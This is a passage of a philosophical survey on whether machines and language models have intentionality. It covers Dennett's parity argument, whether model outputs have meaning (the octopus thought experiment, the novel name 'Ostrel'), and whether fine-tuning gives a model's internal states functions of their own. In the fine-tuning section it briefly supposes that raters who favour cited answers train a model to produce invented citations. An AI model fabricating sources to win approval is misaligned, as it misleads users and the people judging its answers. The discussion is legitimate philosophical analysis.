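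Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, asks what "derived" must mean for Dennett's comparison to work. A trait isn't derived just because something external helps to explain it. Nanay's shirt is white partly because he avoided dripping coffee on it that morning, but nobody would call its colour derived. He argues that a computer's function is derived in a stronger sense. If a programmer designed a computer to do a calculation, that is enough to explain why the calculation is its function, whether or not the computer succeeds.

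Nanay doubts that natural selection can do as much. Some philosophers of biology, including Elliott Sober, argue that selection only eliminates organisms and so can't explain why any particular survivor has its traits. For example, if a mother passes a useful mutation to her daughter, the daughter would have inherited it whether or not her uncle, who lacked it, had died young. Karen Neander replies that selection does help explain traits when its effects build up over generations. But Nanay thinks Dennett has a problem even if Neander is right.

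Selection favoured the hearts of a person's ancestors. To conclude that the person's own heart has the function of pumping, one must assume that it belongs to the same type as theirs, and Nanay argues that there is no satisfactory account of what makes it so. Defining hearts by their function would be circular, since function is what needs explaining. Shape can't define them either, because fish hearts differ from human ones and a malformed heart is still a heart. Descent isn't enough, because an eagle's wing descends from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian but isn't a foreleg, while the eyes of both animals are eyes. The difference seems to be that selection kept favouring eyes for the same thing but began to favour forelimbs for something new. Nanay concludes that this explanation relies on function again.

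Dennett's defenders can fairly reply that what selection favoured is a fact about the past, and that they already use this fact to explain functions, so they can also use it to distinguish wings from forelegs. If the objection succeeded, it would threaten selected functions in general, not just the comparison with machines. Nanay's stronger sense of "derived" also fits the coin detector better than the robot. The builder's design may fully explain why the robot protects the capsule, but it doesn't fully explain a project the robot takes up two centuries later after meeting another robot. Nanay says his argument does not show that computers can't think, or even that their intentionality differs from ours.

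### Parity and interpretation

Dennett draws two conclusions that are easy to confuse. One is parity, the claim that machines can have standards in the same sense as people. The other is that neither people nor machines have standards beyond what interpretation supplies. Someone could accept parity and still think that both people and machines have definite standards.

*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) finds four claims in a related essay by Dennett: humans lack original intentionality, they have only derived intentionality, there is no distinction between the two, and original intentionality doesn't exist. It argues that he establishes none of them for thoughts. The claims are also hard to reconcile, since it makes little sense to say that people have only derived intentionality if it is no different from the original kind. In the 1987 essay, Dennett even says that if anything has original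 intentionality, natural selection does.

Dennett's argument for the second conclusion is that natural selection leaves no instructions for interpreting what it produces. Suppose a frog snaps at a lead pellet. The signal from its eye is false if it means "fly", but true if it means "dark moving patch", in which case the mistake happens later in the brain. Dennett thinks biologists can support one reading over another by asking what the signal normally does for the frog, but where two readings are equally well supported, he denies that any further fact settles which is right. He says the same about words. Suppose a tribe calls the methane in its marshes "glug" and has never encountered acetylene. If a visitor shows them some and they call it "glug" too, there may be no fact about whether they are mistaken.

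This would be a problem for Kripke's account of machines, on which the designer's stipulation settles what counts as a malfunction. Dennett denies that designers have this authority. If someone sets out to make a pocket watch and produces a useless watch that happens to be a superb paperweight, Dennett thinks nothing forces us to say that it is really one or the other. If people are products of selection in the way he describes, they have no special authority over what their own thoughts mean either. Many people find that hard to believe, and Kripke's book includes the protest that a person surely knows directly that they mean addition by "plus".

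Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, agrees with Dennett that human minds are products of natural selection but rejects his second conclusion. She argues that he has the order of explanation backwards. He treats design, even in nature, as something we read into things by interpreting them as if they had reasons. She thinks selection comes first, and that when we say what someone believes, we are guessing what selection or learning designed their mental states to do. Whether the guess is right depends on the history of that selection or learning, which is definite even when our evidence about it is poor.

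One reason to think that a person's beliefs have no definite content is that the meaning of each may depend on the others, so an interpreter can change the reading of one and compensate by changing the readings of others. Millikan replies that natural selection has no beliefs or inferences to reinterpret. She accepts that functions can be unclear, but only in particular places. For example, a peacock's tail is a compromise between flying and attracting mates. She rules out "dark moving patch" as the content of the frog's signal, because a moving patch on the retina doesn't help explain how catching something with its tongue kept a frog alive. She concedes that it may be vague whether the signal is about flies or food.

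Millikan also considers Dennett's example of a chess computer that always brings its queen out early, although its program contains no instruction to do so. She says that if this follows logically from the computer's design, then its makers did design it to bring its queen out early, just as natural selection designed the human digestive system to digest french fries, among other things. A designer's standard can therefore cover moves the designer never thought about.

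Millikan has the better case here, because her view explains why some interpretations of an animal are wrong. Dennett himself relies on history when he says that hearts spread because they circulated blood, which would be true even if nobody had ever interpreted a heart. His examples show that history sometimes leaves a function unsettled, but they don't show that interpretation then settles it. If Millikan is right, a machine's history determines whether it has standards of its own, and the claim that people supply all of its standards has to be checked for each kind of machine. If Dennett is right on both points, people do supply the standards for machines, but only in the way that interpreters also supply them for people. He still requires a good interpretation to pick out a pattern that allows predictions.

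Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defends parity without appealing to evolution. He identifies intentionality with having a finite mechanism, in silicon or in a brain, that produces correct and independent outputs over an unlimited range of inputs. Whether a system has such a mechanism does not depend on the observer. But Choi makes correctness relative to a specified domain, since 1 + 1 = 0 is correct in some number systems, and he sets aside how the mechanism came about. Something still has to specify the domain, so his account leaves Kripke's question about the adding machine open.

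Even if parity holds in principle, actual machines differ in how much their standards depend on what people currently want. A new owner can quickly change what counts as an error for the coin detector, but the robot's builder can't change what counts as an error for the robot while asleep in the capsule. Nobody can change what counts as a mistake in Jones's eyesight just by wanting something different from him.

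## Do a model's words get their meaning from people?

Suppose a user asks a language model to draw a castle out of keyboard characters, name one part of it and describe the picture. The model draws a castle with two towers, writes that the left one is called Ostrel, and adds, "Ostrel is taller than the other tower." The left tower is nine lines high and the right one is six, so the sentence seems true. But nobody had used "Ostrel" for this tower before, since the model had only just drawn it. If the name stands for the tower, what makes it do so?

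A sentence can be true or false only if it means something, so people who say that humans supply every standard for a machine's outputs need to answer whether a model's words get their meaning from people. This section is about the words on the screen, not whether anything inside the model represents the things those words describe.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning. They defined form as the marks or sounds of a language, and meaning as the relation between form and what people use it to communicate.

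In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, the octopus sends the kind of praise B used to send. A may well accept it, but Bender and Koller say that if she does, it is because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear chases A, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help.

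The bear part of the story is less convincing now because current models can offer sensible advice. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, but the models have learned from a great deal of writing about bears, sticks and self-defence. The catapult is a better example because the octopus's reply works, so the argument doesn't depend on a failure that more text might fix.

But the octopus's reply can mean something even if the octopus doesn't understand it. The octopus has no idea what a coconut is, but A still isn't free to read the message however she likes. She would be misreading "great job" if she took it as a weather report, because those words don't mean that in English.

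In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the debate into five positions. The most restrictive, which he attributes to Searle and to Bender and Koller, is that models have only syntax. The second adds relations between words, which would allow a model to infer "vehicle" from "car" without its words having any connection to actual cars. Two more positions hold that the words do refer to things, either because models develop an internal structure that resembles the structure of what people write about, or because causal chains run back through human text to the world. The fifth, which he attributes to Coelho Mollo and Millière among others, limits reference to chatbots trained on human feedback. Søgaard thinks that internal structure and causal chains both contribute, with structure mattering more for colour words and causal chains more for names.

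### Are the words meaningless?

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye defend one of the most restrictive views in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They begin with ambiguous words. A woman called Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they assume that is what she means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that what Sita said was false. If so, her intention helped to determine what "bat" meant, even though her listeners reasonably understood her differently.

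They then extend the argument to all words. The same marks could belong to any number of possible languages, and even within English, "boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but means footwear in Canada. Something has to determine which conventions apply on a particular occasion, and they think it is the speaker's intention. The speaker need not be able to state this intention. If Sita said "bat" because of a thought about the animal, that is enough.

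Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models have no such intentions, partly because training only teaches a model to predict tokens, and partly because the software that prepares its text gives "bat" the same numerical code whichever meaning the writer had in mind. The point about codes is weaker than it looks. As Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, current models then adjust the numbers for each word according to the words around it, so "bank" is represented differently in a sentence about rivers and in one about loans.

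On this view, a model's sentence "Ostrel is taller than the other tower" is neither true nor false, like an ant's trail that happens to look like English. People can still learn from such strings by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them and choosing the most informative interpretation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning". The view explains how a user could learn the height of a tower from a meaningless sentence. It also implies that the model would not have written anything false if it had written that Ostrel was the shorter tower.

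The argument from ambiguity doesn't by itself show that a sentence produced without an intention has no meaning. If nothing determines which kind of bat the sentence is about, it has two possible readings rather than none. To show that it has none, Hattiangadi and Schoubye need their more general claim that without an intention nothing makes the marks English. That claim is convincing for the ant, which has had no contact with English, but less convincing for a language model, whose outputs look like English because it was trained on what English speakers wrote.

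### Meaning that survives copying

Text can have meaning even if whatever produced it had no intentions. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) imagine a page from a book about Shakespeare flying into a faulty photocopier, which copies it although nobody is in charge of the machine or wants the copies. "Shakespeare" on the copies still refers to the poet, because the copies are causally connected in the right way to a page that someone wrote.

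Lederman and Mahowald defend a view they call bibliotechnism, on which language models are a technology for passing on culture, like libraries and printing presses, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. Because models write new sentences rather than only copying old ones, the view has to explain how new text could get its meaning from human text. Lederman and Mahowald start with simpler programs. One picks single words at random from human texts. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the words happen to form "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the words came together by chance. Another program takes an existing sentence and replaces the names in it. If it produces "Plato was born in 1564", the new sentence is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the grammatical structure of the original.

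Some argue that language models preserve intelligibility. Text is intelligible in English if someone could understand it according to the conventions of English. Models trained on intelligible text nearly always produce intelligible text, while models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. So the words in a new sentence inherit their individual meanings from human text, and the sentence as a whole inherits its intelligibility.

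Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies are meaningful but deny that the same is true of language models' outputs. They imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If the community's texts also had the same statistical patterns as English texts, a model trained on them would plausibly learn the same internal numbers as a model trained on English and give the same outputs. They conclude that models are sensitive only to statistical stand-ins for intelligibility.

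But a photocopier would also make the same marks from a page of English* as from an identical page of English, and each copy would still mean what its original means. People who speak English* understand texts written in it, so the training texts in the thought experiment still have a meaning, though a different one. The thought experiment does show that nothing inside the model determines whether its outputs are in English or English*, which is what we would expect if the outputs get their meaning from the training texts.

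Søgaard raises a similar problem. Suppose two companies fine-tune copies of the same model for different purposes and happen to end up with identical models. He asks whether the same output from each could mean different things because of their histories, and presents this as a difficulty for theories that rely on outside causes. But the same printed word often has different meanings for this reason. "Gift" means a present in English and poison in German. He also objects that a model could have the right causal history and yet have learned only that capital letters tend to follow full stops. This is a good objection to the idea that causal history is enough for understanding, but a weaker one to inherited meaning, since a photocopy can keep the meaning of the original even though the photocopier understands nothing.

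### A name nobody has used before

Inheritance can explain the meaning of "taller" and "tower" in the sentence about the castle, but not of "Ostrel", because no text the model learned from contained that name for the tower. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem and regard it as a serious challenge to the view they defend.

Their examples include a picture much like the castle and a guessing game. In the game, they asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name and give true facts about the person without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but much of the description also fits his ally Saint-Just, so it is debatable whether the description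 identifies one man. The castle example is clearer because the reader can see which tower the name is for.

If a model has no intentions, some person's intentions might give the new name its meaning. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates and offer a counterexample to each.

| Whose intentions? | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| People who rate the model's answers | Models that never had such feedback also produce text that seems meaningful |
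| Developers | One team builds a model as a chatbot, and another builds the same model only to measure how probable sentences are; it would be odd if only the chatbot's words had meaning |
| The user who wrote the prompt | A program generates prompts at random, and one happens to ask for a new name |
| Readers | A frog evolves a croak that sounds like "rain" and gives it only on nights before rain; listeners can learn about the next day's weather from it, but it isn't a word |

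These cases suggest that none of the four is always necessary, but they don't show that a name could refer without any of them. All four may be present in an ordinary conversation about the castle, and someone who thinks people supply the meaning could say that any one is enough. The cases also rely on judgements that not everyone shares. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that a name produced in response to a random prompt refers to nothing.

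Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, thinks the meaning comes from the developers' intentions. He imagines sharing an email account with his son, who is also called Samuel. When a bank's software sends an offer to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. The people who set up the system only needed to intend, in general, that its messages refer to customers. Similarly, a thermostat can display a truth about the temperature because somebody designed it to. Wheeler argues that ChatGPT's designers built it to give true and relevant answers, so its sentences can be true or false. This could cover Ostrel too, since a general intention can apply to things the designers never thought about.

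A designer's purpose can make truth the standard for an answer, but it is less clear that this purpose determines what the answer means. Suppose a company builds a bluffing game in which the model has to give false answers, and the model says that the capital of Poland is Kraków. The answer succeeds by the company's standard because it is false, and it is false because of what the words mean in English. Wheeler could reply that the company still intends the model to produce English, but the company didn't choose what English words mean.

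Wheeler also rejects the philosopher Steffen Koch's proposal that models join the chains of communication through which people pass names to one another. He says that training treats online posts purely as data about word sequences, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy. This argument is inconclusive, because a photocopier responds only to light and dark, yet the words on its copies still refer to things. Wheeler does agree with Koch that a model's words would mean nothing if the people who wrote its training text had not meant something by it.

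Perhaps the model itself intends "Ostrel" to name the tower. Lederman and Mahowald point out that this would solve their problem, and that it follows naturally from interpretationism. On this view, which they associate with Dennett, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them is a good way to explain its behaviour, whether or not the system is conscious. They think new names provide some evidence that models have intentions in this sense. If models do, the name doesn't get its meaning from any person's intention. But Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy for the more modest answer that most of a model's text inherits its meaning and its new names don't refer to anything.

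The castle case may have a simpler explanation. Before using the name, the model wrote that the left tower was called Ostrel. If the words "the left tower" inherit their meaning from English, they refer to a particular part of the picture, and the sentence is an instruction to call that part Ostrel. On the standard theory, however, a name can be introduced only by someone who intends to introduce it. So this explanation works only if the conventions of a language can introduce a name without that intention.

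### Relying on an existing language

Grindrod doubts that a model's internal states have content but thinks its words can be meaningful anyway. Theories of thought have to explain how content arises where there was none, but a language user relies on a system that is already meaningful, so the requirements for meaningful speech may be easier to meet. He applies two theories of language to show how this might work.

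The philosopher Gareth Evans thought that every name has a practice attached to it, a body of information that its users share. Some users, whom he called producers, can recognise the thing named and add to the information. Others, the consumers, rely on what producers have contributed. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet they still refer to him when they use it. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers too, because they have stored much of the information that goes with names.

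Ostrel is awkward for this account because somebody has to start the practice of using a new name, and Grindrod says that models are only ever consumers. He might say that "Ostrel" becomes a name when the user looks at the picture and starts using the word. But the tower consists of characters in the model's own output, so the model has much more direct access to it than to Aristotle. This may be a rare case in which a language model could be a producer.

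Evans thought that a speaker must intend to take part in a particular naming practice, partly because many names are shared. Grindrod considers a version of the theory without this requirement. He mentions Eliot Michaelson's suggestion that later events can help determine what a word referred to. For example, if the user then asks why Ostrel has no windows, and the rest of the conversation treats Ostrel as the left tower, that could help settle what the name referred to in the model's first sentence.

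Millikan's theory of language works better for new names. She explains words and grammatical forms much as she explains animal signals and human beliefs, by the functions they were selected for. People keep using a form of words because speakers and hearers both benefit from the response it usually produces. The function of statements, for instance, is to produce true beliefs in hearers. A statement's meaning depends on this history, and the speaker need not be in any particular mental state when making it.

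According to Grindrod, this explains the difference between an ant and a language model. A word's function helps explain where people have used it, and a model that has learned those patterns reproduces the word partly because of that function, whereas the function plays no part in why an ant's trail resembles the word. He admits that this is an unusual way for a function to explain a word's use, since people don't learn to speak by analyzing huge collections of text.

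"Ostrel" has no history of use, but the practice of naming something and then using the name is very old. On Millikan's theory, old practices can produce new meanings. Honeybees dance to tell other bees where to find nectar, and a dance can indicate a place that no bee has danced about before, because the rule connecting dances to places is already established. Similarly, an established practice connects a sentence that introduces a name to later sentences that use it. If the model produces "Ostrel" because it has learned this pattern, the name can refer to the tower even if nobody intended it to.

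### Practices and purposes

Grindrod describes models as "parasitic on human language users, as all consumers are". People depend on other speakers in the same way. Kripke pointed out that someone whose only belief about Einstein is the false one that he invented the atomic bomb can still refer to Einstein. The name reached the speaker through other people, and their use of it connects it to the man. If a model's words are borrowed because they depend on a practice that others created, most human words are borrowed too.

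Intentions may well have been necessary to create the practice, but Grindrod cites Emma Borg's observation that this would not make them necessary every time someone follows it. The first people to call a city Warsaw presumably meant to name it, but a sign painter who thinks Warsaw is a brand of beer can still paint a sign that refers to the city. No one can change the sign's meaning just by wanting it to mean something else. English is unlike Dennett's coin detector, which can acquire a new standard as soon as a new owner has a use for it. If a model says that a fortnight lasts ten days, the statement is false in English even if its developer, its raters and the user all wish it were true.

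The third premise of the argument that people set the standards for machines refers to the people who design a machine, rate its outputs or use it. But the meaning of "fortnight" comes from a much larger group, most of whom died before language models existed. A defender of the argument can widen the premise to include everyone who has helped to shape the language. The premise is then much more plausible, but it no longer separates machines from people, because the same group gives people's words their meanings.

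The practice itself probably consists of purposes, since English exists because people wanted to warn, ask, trade and joke, and it would lose its point if nobody wanted to do such things. If so, a model's words owe their meaning to human life in a broad sense. But it doesn't follow that a particular output means what it does because of what anyone wanted from it. The accidental photocopy also depends on an author's purposes, although nobody had any purpose in making it.

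English also leaves open whether an output is supposed to be true. It determines what would make "Ostrel is taller than the other tower" true, but the same sentence could appear in a fairy tale, where nobody would check it against a picture. Usually the user's request settles this. In the castle example, the user asked for a description, so the sentence is supposed to be true, and the two towers determine whether it is. If Millikan is right about the function of statements, the practice itself also makes truth the default standard, so a false statement fails unless the context, such as a fairy tale or a bluffing game, sets that standard aside.

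### Following norms without owning them

Leighton argues in *Do LLMs Speak?* that language models take part in language by responding to its norms without owning them. Responding to norms means tracking how a conversation is going, and adjusting and repairing what one has said so that people can keep coordinating. Owning them means treating what one says as a commitment for which others can hold one to account. When a model says that Paris is the capital of France, people can use the answer to plan a trip, draw conclusions from it and challenge it, and the model will adjust if corrected. Leighton considers this real participation, though the model can't take responsibility for what it says.

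Leighton denies that using language always requires the kind of intention described by the philosopher Paul Grice, in which a speaker intends to affect listeners partly by getting them to recognise that very intention. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" communicates without intending anything so complicated. This is a good objection to Grice's account as a general requirement, but it doesn't affect Hattiangadi and Schoubye. They require only that a suitable thought explain the speaker's words, and the child's wish for a cookie explains why the child says "want".

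Accepting corrections shows that a model responds to norms only if it also rejects mistaken ones. If the user says, "Let's call the right tower Ostrel instead," the model should use the new name, since people in a conversation can agree to rename things. If the user then says that the six-line tower is taller than the nine-line one, the model should disagree, because people can't change a tower's height by agreement. A model that gives way in both cases is following the user and not the norms of English. A proper test of Leighton's claim would therefore need to include mistaken corrections as well as sound ones.

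A model that passed this test would differ from a pocket calculator, which gives correct sums but doesn't react when somebody disputes one. If the model learned to do this from text in which people correct themselves and defend what they have said, that would explain how it came to respond to norms, but wouldn't show that it doesn't respond to them. Children also learn to handle corrections partly by seeing how other people do it.

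People can follow the norms of a language without making the claims they express. A court interpreter who translates a witness's lie follows the norms of two languages, but the lie belongs to the witness, and the interpreter is responsible only for translating accurately. A language model differs from an interpreter because there may be no one whose claim it is conveying. If it had written that Ostrel was the shorter tower, the sentence would have been false, but no person would have made the claim. The developers might be responsible for releasing a model that makes such mistakes, as a publisher can be responsible for errors in an atlas, but they would not have said anything about the tower.

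## Can training give a system functions of its own?

A language model's words may get their meaning from English, but no community of speakers has agreed on what the numbers inside the model stand for. When a user asks for the capital of Poland, the model computes many numbers before it produces "Warsaw". If some pattern in those numbers is about Poland, whether or not anyone reads it that way, something other than a public language must make it so. Some philosophers think training can do this, much as evolution made a signal in a frog's brain represent flies.

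### How a frog can be wrong

A frog's eye sends the same signal for a passing fly as for a lead pellet flicked past it, and the frog snaps at both. If the signal were about whatever causes it, it would mean "fly or pellet", and a frog that swallowed a pellet would have made no mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains it with a brain state that dogs normally cause but that a horse sets off in bad light. If the state means whatever sets it off, it correctly represents the horse.

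Teleosemantic theories deal with this problem by holding that what a mental representation is about depends at least partly on functions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. In most versions these are selected functions, the effects that explain why something still exists. Frogs have the signal today because it led their ancestors to food, and pellets had nothing to do with that. So when the signal leads a frog to swallow a pellet, it fails to do what explains its existence, which is an error whether or not anyone observes it.

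A signal can have a function that it rarely performs. In Ruth Millikan's version of the theory, developed in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), the conditions that matter are those that explain past success, however unusual. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, though most never do. Even if a frog lived in a pond so full of drifting seeds that most of its snaps caught nothing edible, its signal would still be about food.

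Millikan also starts from what uses a signal instead of what causes it. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, illustrates this with honeybees. Suppose two seconds of vertical waggling sends the watching bees 400 metres towards the sun. In the past, flying there after such a dance helped the hive when there was nectar at that spot, so the dance means there is nectar 400 metres away in that direction, and it is false if there is none.

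### Functions from learning

Frogs and bees inherit these signals, but people learn most of what they think about. *Learning and Selection* (Kingsbury 2008) gives the example of beliefs about protons, which natural selection can't have favoured because nobody had any until recently. One of Millikan's answers is that evolution gave the learning mechanism a general function, and each thing learned through it derives a specific function from that general one. If babies have a mechanism for keeping track of people by their faces, what a baby learns about its father's face has the function of tracking its father.

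Shea thinks this works for faces but not for more general learning. Someone who often hears a loon, a water bird, may come to recognise its call. If the mechanism that learned the call evolved simply to find patterns in sounds, its function doesn't determine whether the listener's new state is about loons, one particular loon, or a sequence of notes. He therefore allows that learning can create functions directly, as one of three processes that can stabilise a behaviour.

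| Process | Example | Why the behaviour persists |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | A male spider approaches a female that may eat him | Males that did so left offspring |
| Learning from feedback | A child claps | Clapping has made a parent smile |
| Contribution to an organism's persistence | A bacterium changes direction when it detects a harmful chemical | Doing so has kept that same bacterium alive |

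Shea keeps the list short because a broader definition would include too much. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. By that definition, a leaking gas hose could have the function of leaking if the gas poisons everyone who comes close enough to repair it. Shea also requires that a system be able to produce the outcome from a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.

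A learned function need not benefit the learner. In Shea's example, a rat learns to press a lever that electrically stimulates the reward centres of its brain. Pressing the lever acquires a function, although it doesn't help the rat survive or reproduce.

A machine can acquire a function in the same way. Shea describes a simple robot that moves along a line and stops at a place determined by an internal setting, which occasionally changes at random. When the robot happens to stop at a power source, recharging fixes the setting. From then on, reaching the power source is the robot's function, and if electrical noise makes it stop somewhere else, it has failed. If the robot had come together by accident, no stopping place would have been better or worse than any other before its first recharge.

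### The argument from fine-tuning

Coelho Mollo and Millière (preprint 2023, revised version published 2026) apply this kind of theory to language models. They hold that an internal state is about something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection gave it the function of carrying that information.

The first condition is fairly easy to meet. In Shea's definition, one thing's being in state F carries information about another's being in state G if the first changes the probability of the second, so that P(G | F) ≠ P(G). Smoke carries information about fire because fire is more likely where there is smoke. A model trained only on text can have states that carry information about Poland at second hand, because people who have been there wrote some of the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people's thoughts about enriched uranium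 also depend on what others have said and written, but are still about uranium.

The second condition is harder to meet, because pre-training only compares predicted tokens with actual ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish proximate from ultimate functions. A model's proximate function is to predict the next token, and its ultimate functions are whatever it is supposed to achieve by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. Similarly, a bee that follows a dance has the proximate function of flying a certain distance, which serves the ultimate function of feeding the hive.

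They argue that fine-tuning for factual accuracy can supply an ultimate function of this kind. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and prefer whichever is more truthful. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then adjusts the model to make the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. Suppose the question is what the capital of Poland is, and the two answers are "Warsaw" and "Kraków". Both are fluent, but the judges prefer "Warsaw" because it is true. If some internal state carries information about which city is the capital and makes "Warsaw" more likely, training will tend to strengthen its influence. The state then persists partly because it carries that information, and it fails if it leads the model to answer "Kraków".

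The argument doesn't require the model to be very accurate. A model that sometimes invents facts is like a frog that sometimes snaps at pellets instead of flies. Coelho Mollo and Millière extend the argument to training for helpfulness, since whether advice helps someone depends on more than its wording. More tentatively, they suggest that pre-training alone may select for internal states that represent the world in limited domains such as board games.

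In the simplified example, the judges reward only truth. Whether real fine-tuning selects for truth is an empirical question, and even with perfect judges, there are several philosophical objections to the claim that training gives a model functions of its own.

### Does training select anything?

Selection normally involves rivals, some of which leave more copies than others. Kingsbury adapts a definition of selection as repeated cycles of copying and variation, where the environment affects which variants get copied. Waves on a beach grind soft rocks into sand and leave the hard ones. This only sorts the rocks, because hard rocks don't produce more hard rocks, and nobody would say that their hardness is for surviving the waves. Kingsbury thinks that a pigeon learning to peck a button for food may be a case of selection, since successful pecks lead to more pecks, but that many ways of acquiring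 beliefs are not.

RLHF looks quite like the pigeon's learning. The model produces various answers, and those that earn a high reward become more likely. DPO looks less like the pigeon's learning because it can use a fixed set of answer pairs, and the software calculates changes to the model's parameters without competition between rival versions. If functions require selection in Kingsbury's sense, DPO may not create any.

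Shea's account avoids this difficulty because it requires only that past outcomes helped, through learning, to produce the system's present disposition. This seems the better test. A child who burns a finger on a stove once and never touches it again has learned to avoid the stove in order not to get burned, even though no competing habits were involved. But the test still requires the outcome to explain why the disposition exists. Some of a model's internal states may survive training only as by-products, like a heart's thumping, and others may survive because training never affected them.

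### The people who set the target

Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a blog post in which Coelho Mollo and Millière summarised their paper, objects that somebody chose factual accuracy as the target and hired the judges. He compares a language model with a PID controller, a common device for keeping something such as an oven at a set temperature. Engineers also tune the controller's internal states to guide successful behaviour. Since people do the tuning and judge the success in both cases, he asks why only the language model should have states with a meaning of their own.

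A thermostat illustrates the objection. An engineer decides that the heating should come on below 20 °C, picks a metal strip that bends as the room cools, and adjusts it until it works. If the strip sticks, the thermostat fails by her standard. Shea counts functions that come from deliberate design, but says that they can't explain where underived content comes from, because they depend on what the designer had in mind. Likewise, if a language model's developers want accurate answers, perhaps accuracy is the standard only because they want it.

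A system's selected function can differ from its designer's purpose. Suppose developers ask raters to reward true answers, but the raters have no time to check them and tend to prefer answers that cite a journal. Training then strengthens states that produce citations, including invented ones. The developers still want true answers, but these states persist because citations won approval. Producing citations is therefore the selected function of these states, although none of the developers wanted it and the raters may not have noticed they were rewarding it.

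The engineer's thermostat leaves little room for such a difference, because she knows what the strip does and put it there for that reason. A thermostat that adjusts its own settings according to how quickly the room warms up is a closer comparison. Its settings persist because of their effects, so they may well have functions too on Shea's theory. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this fairly easily, since they think quite simple systems can have states with content.

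Selective breeding is a better example than the thermostat for judging whether the selector's purpose matters. Breeders of pointers selected dogs that froze and faced a game bird when they smelled one, because hunters wanted to find birds. Pointing now has the function of indicating birds, as the breeders intended, so the function may seem to be simply the breeders' purpose.

When people select things for a purpose, the selection can produce a function that conflicts with that purpose. Farmers have weeded rice fields by hand for many centuries, pulling up barnyard grass and leaving the rice. Some barnyard grass has come to look so much like young rice that farmers often miss it. The farmers judged the plants one by one, as raters judge a model's answers, but the function of the resemblance is to keep the weed in the ground, which is the opposite of what the farmers wanted.

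Selection in nature also often depends on what some animal wants. Bees want nectar, and their choices helped to determine the colours of flowers. But attracting pollinators is the function of a petal's colour because doing so helped earlier plants to reproduce. The bees' desire for nectar helped to cause this function but isn't what the function consists of. The same can be true of the judges' wish for truth and a function in a language model.

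A selected function is also harder to change than the standard for Dennett's coin detector. Someone who buys a pointer as a pet may want it never to point, but this doesn't change what its pointing instinct is for.

Supporters of the first view can fairly reply that people still chose the target, and that the function wouldn't exist without them. But it doesn't follow that people decide what the resulting states are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière now take seriously the possibility that models have "alien" contents that don't match human concepts, because models and people were shaped by such different pressures. If so, a researcher who labels a state "Poland" could be wrong about what it represents.

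The comparison with animals is also less secure because a language model may not care about anything, and some philosophers think that a system can have standards of its own only if something is at stake for it. In experiments Shea discusses, volunteers learn to press one key for one picture and another key for a second picture, earning points that they can exchange for money. The experimenter decides which key earns points, but the volunteers care about the money. Shea's account of learning doesn't require that anything be at stake for the learner. He says that the habit is explained well enough by the fact that the points reinforced it, and that why they did so is a further question.

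### Is fine-tuning too small a change?

Grindrod, who thinks a model's words can be meaningful because the model relies on an existing language, objects that fine-tuning is a "relatively marginal procedure". Pre-training produces most of what makes language models impressive, so he finds it odd that a comparatively small adjustment afterwards should determine whether they have content.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this confuses how impressive a system's outputs are with whether its states are about anything. The two have little to do with each other, they argue, since simple animals can have states with content and a sophisticated system could lack them. For their purposes it doesn't matter how much fine-tuning improves a model, as long as it introduces a standard that depends on the world.

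The reply is convincing about size. Selection can also give an old structure a new function. Feathers probably evolved in dinosaurs that couldn't fly, but birds' wing feathers now have a function in flight because their use in flight helps explain why birds still have them. Similarly, pre-training might create a state that tracks capital cities, and fine-tuning might then preserve it because it leads to true answers.

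But fine-tuning has to be part of the reason the state persists. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that both RLHF and DPO include a constraint that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Some states may therefore survive because of the constraint, whether or not they help the model answer truthfully. This suggests a better version of Grindrod's objection, which is that fine-tuning gives new functions only to the states whose influence it changed or would otherwise have reduced. Coelho Mollo and Millière already limit their claim to subjects on which the training emphasised accuracy, and this objection would limit it further.

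### The same numbers without the history

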